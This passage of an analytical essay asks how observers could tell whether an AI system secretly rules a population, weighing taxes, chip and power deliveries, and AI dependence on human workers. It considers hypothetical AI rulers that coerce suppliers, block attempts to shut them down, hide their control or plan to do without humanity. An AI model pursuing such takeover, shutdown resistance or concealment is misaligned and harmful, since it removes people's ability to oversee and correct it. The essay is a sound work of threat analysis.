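Income from AI would also be harder to measure than oil. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that officials would struggle to work out the "pay" of an AI "worker", and that taxing firms for using other companies' models could encourage them to develop their own. A human government that lived on AI taxes would therefore still need to know a lot about companies, though not necessarily about households. An AI ruler that ran the companies itself could take what it needed without taxing them.

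*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people would stop earning wages but argues that they would still own the capital and so receive the income. If AI systems did earn wages, adding more of them might push those wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax away more than half of any excess. According to the reply, power would probably end up with a small group of people, and the disempowerment of everybody is about ten times less likely unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is a reasonable answer to a gradual scenario in which property law still works. But owning capital offers little protection against a usurper, since shares in a company are worth something only if the people or machines running the courts and registries honour them.

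Jedlička has a different complaint, that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. They show a society moving towards catastrophe with little opposition, but he expects that conflict and organised resistance would change its course. How well people could resist depends on what they can withhold. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that ordinary people get their say from paying taxes. He thinks part of their leverage comes from being needed to do the work, at least for now. On this view, an AI ruler could remain vulnerable to a strike long after it stopped needing people's money.

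### What the machines still need

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, and build more data centres.

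Today's AI systems still depend heavily on people. Cotra debated when that might change with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She guessed that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain and count them.

Memory chips show how hard one part of that chain would be to replace. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that three companies make roughly 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and that AI data centres are expected to consume about 70 per cent of the supply in 2026. One of the three, South Korea's SK Hynix, took in a record $78.3 billion in the third quarter (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company blamed the shortage on difficult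 manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build a plant, in results quoted in TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that one new $13 billion plant will not open until 2030.

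SK Hynix has an interest in predicting strong demand, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that the industry will later have too much capacity. The shortage is still good evidence that even a very rich buyer cannot get a new chip plant quickly. It is weaker evidence that such a plant needs people, because a fully automated one would also take years to build.

Lee's argument that chipmaking depends on know-how is more directly about people. He thinks that if every employee in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that may never have been written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a more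 capable system might work out the rest by trial and error.

They also disagree about robots. Manufacturers already produce thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra accepts that they are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their software, while Lee puts more weight on the hardware. A robot has trouble picking up an object without crushing it, and if a motor in its elbow fails every week, nobody will want to pay for the repairs. Robots would also increase the demand for chips. TechRadar reports that Micron, another of the three memory makers, estimates a humanoid robot could need 200 gigabytes of memory or more. An AI ruler that replaced its repair workers with robots would for a time depend even more on the people in the memory plants.

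Electricity is a more immediate need. A data centre cut off from the grid stops within hours or days, once its batteries and generator fuel run out. People operate and repair most of the grid. Replacing damaged equipment can be slow, and in recent years utilities have often waited two years or more for a large transformer.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, partly because AI might invent something different from today's robots and chip plants. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years. Neither can point to a good record of similar forecasts. But both believe AI systems depend on people now, and even on Cotra's view that dependence could last into the 2030s.

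The number of people needed could fall sharply before it reaches zero. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions a possible intermediate stage in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Lee can imagine people with cameras and earpieces doing whatever an AI tells them, though he hopes they would refuse. He thinks this would still take far more than a thousand people, because the jobs are scattered. If the system needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the work that the machines can't.

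An AI that needed tens of millions of workers in many countries would have to govern or trade with much of the world. One that needed only a thousand could keep them in one guarded compound and ignore everyone else.

### Telling an order from a purchase

While an AI ruler still depends on people, regular deliveries of parts, fuel and repair work could be evidence of its control, as tax receipts were for earlier rulers. Measuring control without money has precedents, since mine labour and cloth made up most of what Toledo demanded from Chucuito. But deliveries are weaker evidence than taxes, because a company can receive chips every month simply by paying for them, without governing the supplier.

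A shortage of memory chips makes it easier to tell whether a plant is obeying an AI system or just selling to it, because another customer will usually offer more. If the plant keeps sending its chips to the system for half of what others would pay, it is probably following orders. It could also be honouring an old contract, so an observer would need to see what happened when the contract ran out.

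The tests of routine taxation can be adapted in the same way.

| What a tax official would look for | The equivalent for deliveries | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|
| People pay when no soldiers are nearby | Parts arrive on time without fresh threats | The AI pays a good price |
| One village's rate can change | One plant's quota changes and its output follows | A contractor makes up the difference elsewhere |
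| The accounts name people in arrears | The AI can name the workshop behind a missing shipment | Managers blame someone else |
| Officials renew the register | Inspectors check machines, staff and stocks again on site | Managers prepare for the visit |

The second and third tests matter most when there are only a few suppliers. If an AI system tells the heads of three chip companies to deliver a million modules each, and they do, it has shown control over three organisations, much as a king who received tribute from three lords had control over those lords. If the system can also reduce the quota at one factory where half the staff are ill, and find out which subcontractor sent it faulty parts, its control extends below the company heads.

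The Soviet Union ran much of its economy by quota, and its experience shows why the records have to be renewed. Planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so a factory manager who could make 1,200 machines had good reason to make only 1,020 when the target was 1,000, and to hide the rest of his capacity. The planners got regular deliveries but didn't know how much the factory could make. An AI system with sensors on every machine might find this out more easily, as long as it didn't depend on the same manager to install and repair them.

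Some deliveries also reveal a loss of control sooner than others. If workers stop supplying electricity, the effect is obvious within days, but if they stop supplying computers, it may take years to notice. Suppose an AI system runs on 100,000 servers and 5 per cent of them fail for good each year. With no replacements, it would still have about 77,000 after five years and 60,000 after ten, though in practice old machines would probably fail faster. Running servers are therefore very weak evidence that the AI still controls the people who make them, while a steady supply of power is good evidence that somebody can keep the grid workers at their jobs.

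### An AI that does not want to govern

These tests could miss an AI system whose only aim is for people to leave it alone. If it had its own power and spare parts, it could let a country run its own schools, courts and tax office, and intervene only when someone tried to shut it down. Rulers whose armies threatened places across Mann's larger radius usually wanted tribute, but an AI like this would collect nothing. The inhabitants might not discover the limits of their freedom until engineers tried and failed to disconnect a data centre.

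An AI ruler might instead want to remove people altogether. Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and human extinction by default, because a superintelligent system could pursue its goals better without humans, whether or not it hated them. Such a system would first have to stop depending on people. The Sociable's summary of a report by the research institute RAND lists the ability to survive without human maintainers among the things an AI would need before it could wipe out humanity. Planned Obsolescence agrees that an AI that killed everybody too early would destroy itself as well, but argues that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI that had secured control would have no reason to hurry.

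People could therefore be delivering parts on time, and even living fairly well, under a system that intended to do without them later. Their deliveries would be evidence of its control but not of its plans. A fall in deliveries would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that workers had stopped obeying or that the system had stopped needing them. If deliveries stopped and the data centres shut down once their stocks of fuel and parts ran out, the workers would still have leverage, but they would have lost it if the data centres kept running and expanding.

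The absence of revenue is poor evidence that people are in charge, because an AI ruler may not need any. Suppose 100 of 1,000 countries are secretly under AI control, and in 50 of those 100 the AI takes regular deliveries by command. Observers report the same pattern in nine of the other 900, where a human government gives the orders through the same software. Of the 59 countries with the pattern, 50 are under AI control, or about 85 per cent. Of the 941 without it, another 50 are, or about 5 per cent. Finding no deliveries therefore lowers the chance of AI control only from 10 per cent to about 5. If just ten of the 100 AI rulers needed anything from people, finding no deliveries would lower it only to about 9 per cent.

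If an AI system can adjust, check and enforce regular payments or deliveries, it very probably controls the people who make them. The absence of such payments doesn't show that it lacks control, because it may have no use for what people produce. Humans could show that they were still in control only by overruling the system on something it had reason to protect, for example by shutting down a data centre it was using and keeping it off. Even that would be weak evidence if the system had 50 other data centres and did not need that one.
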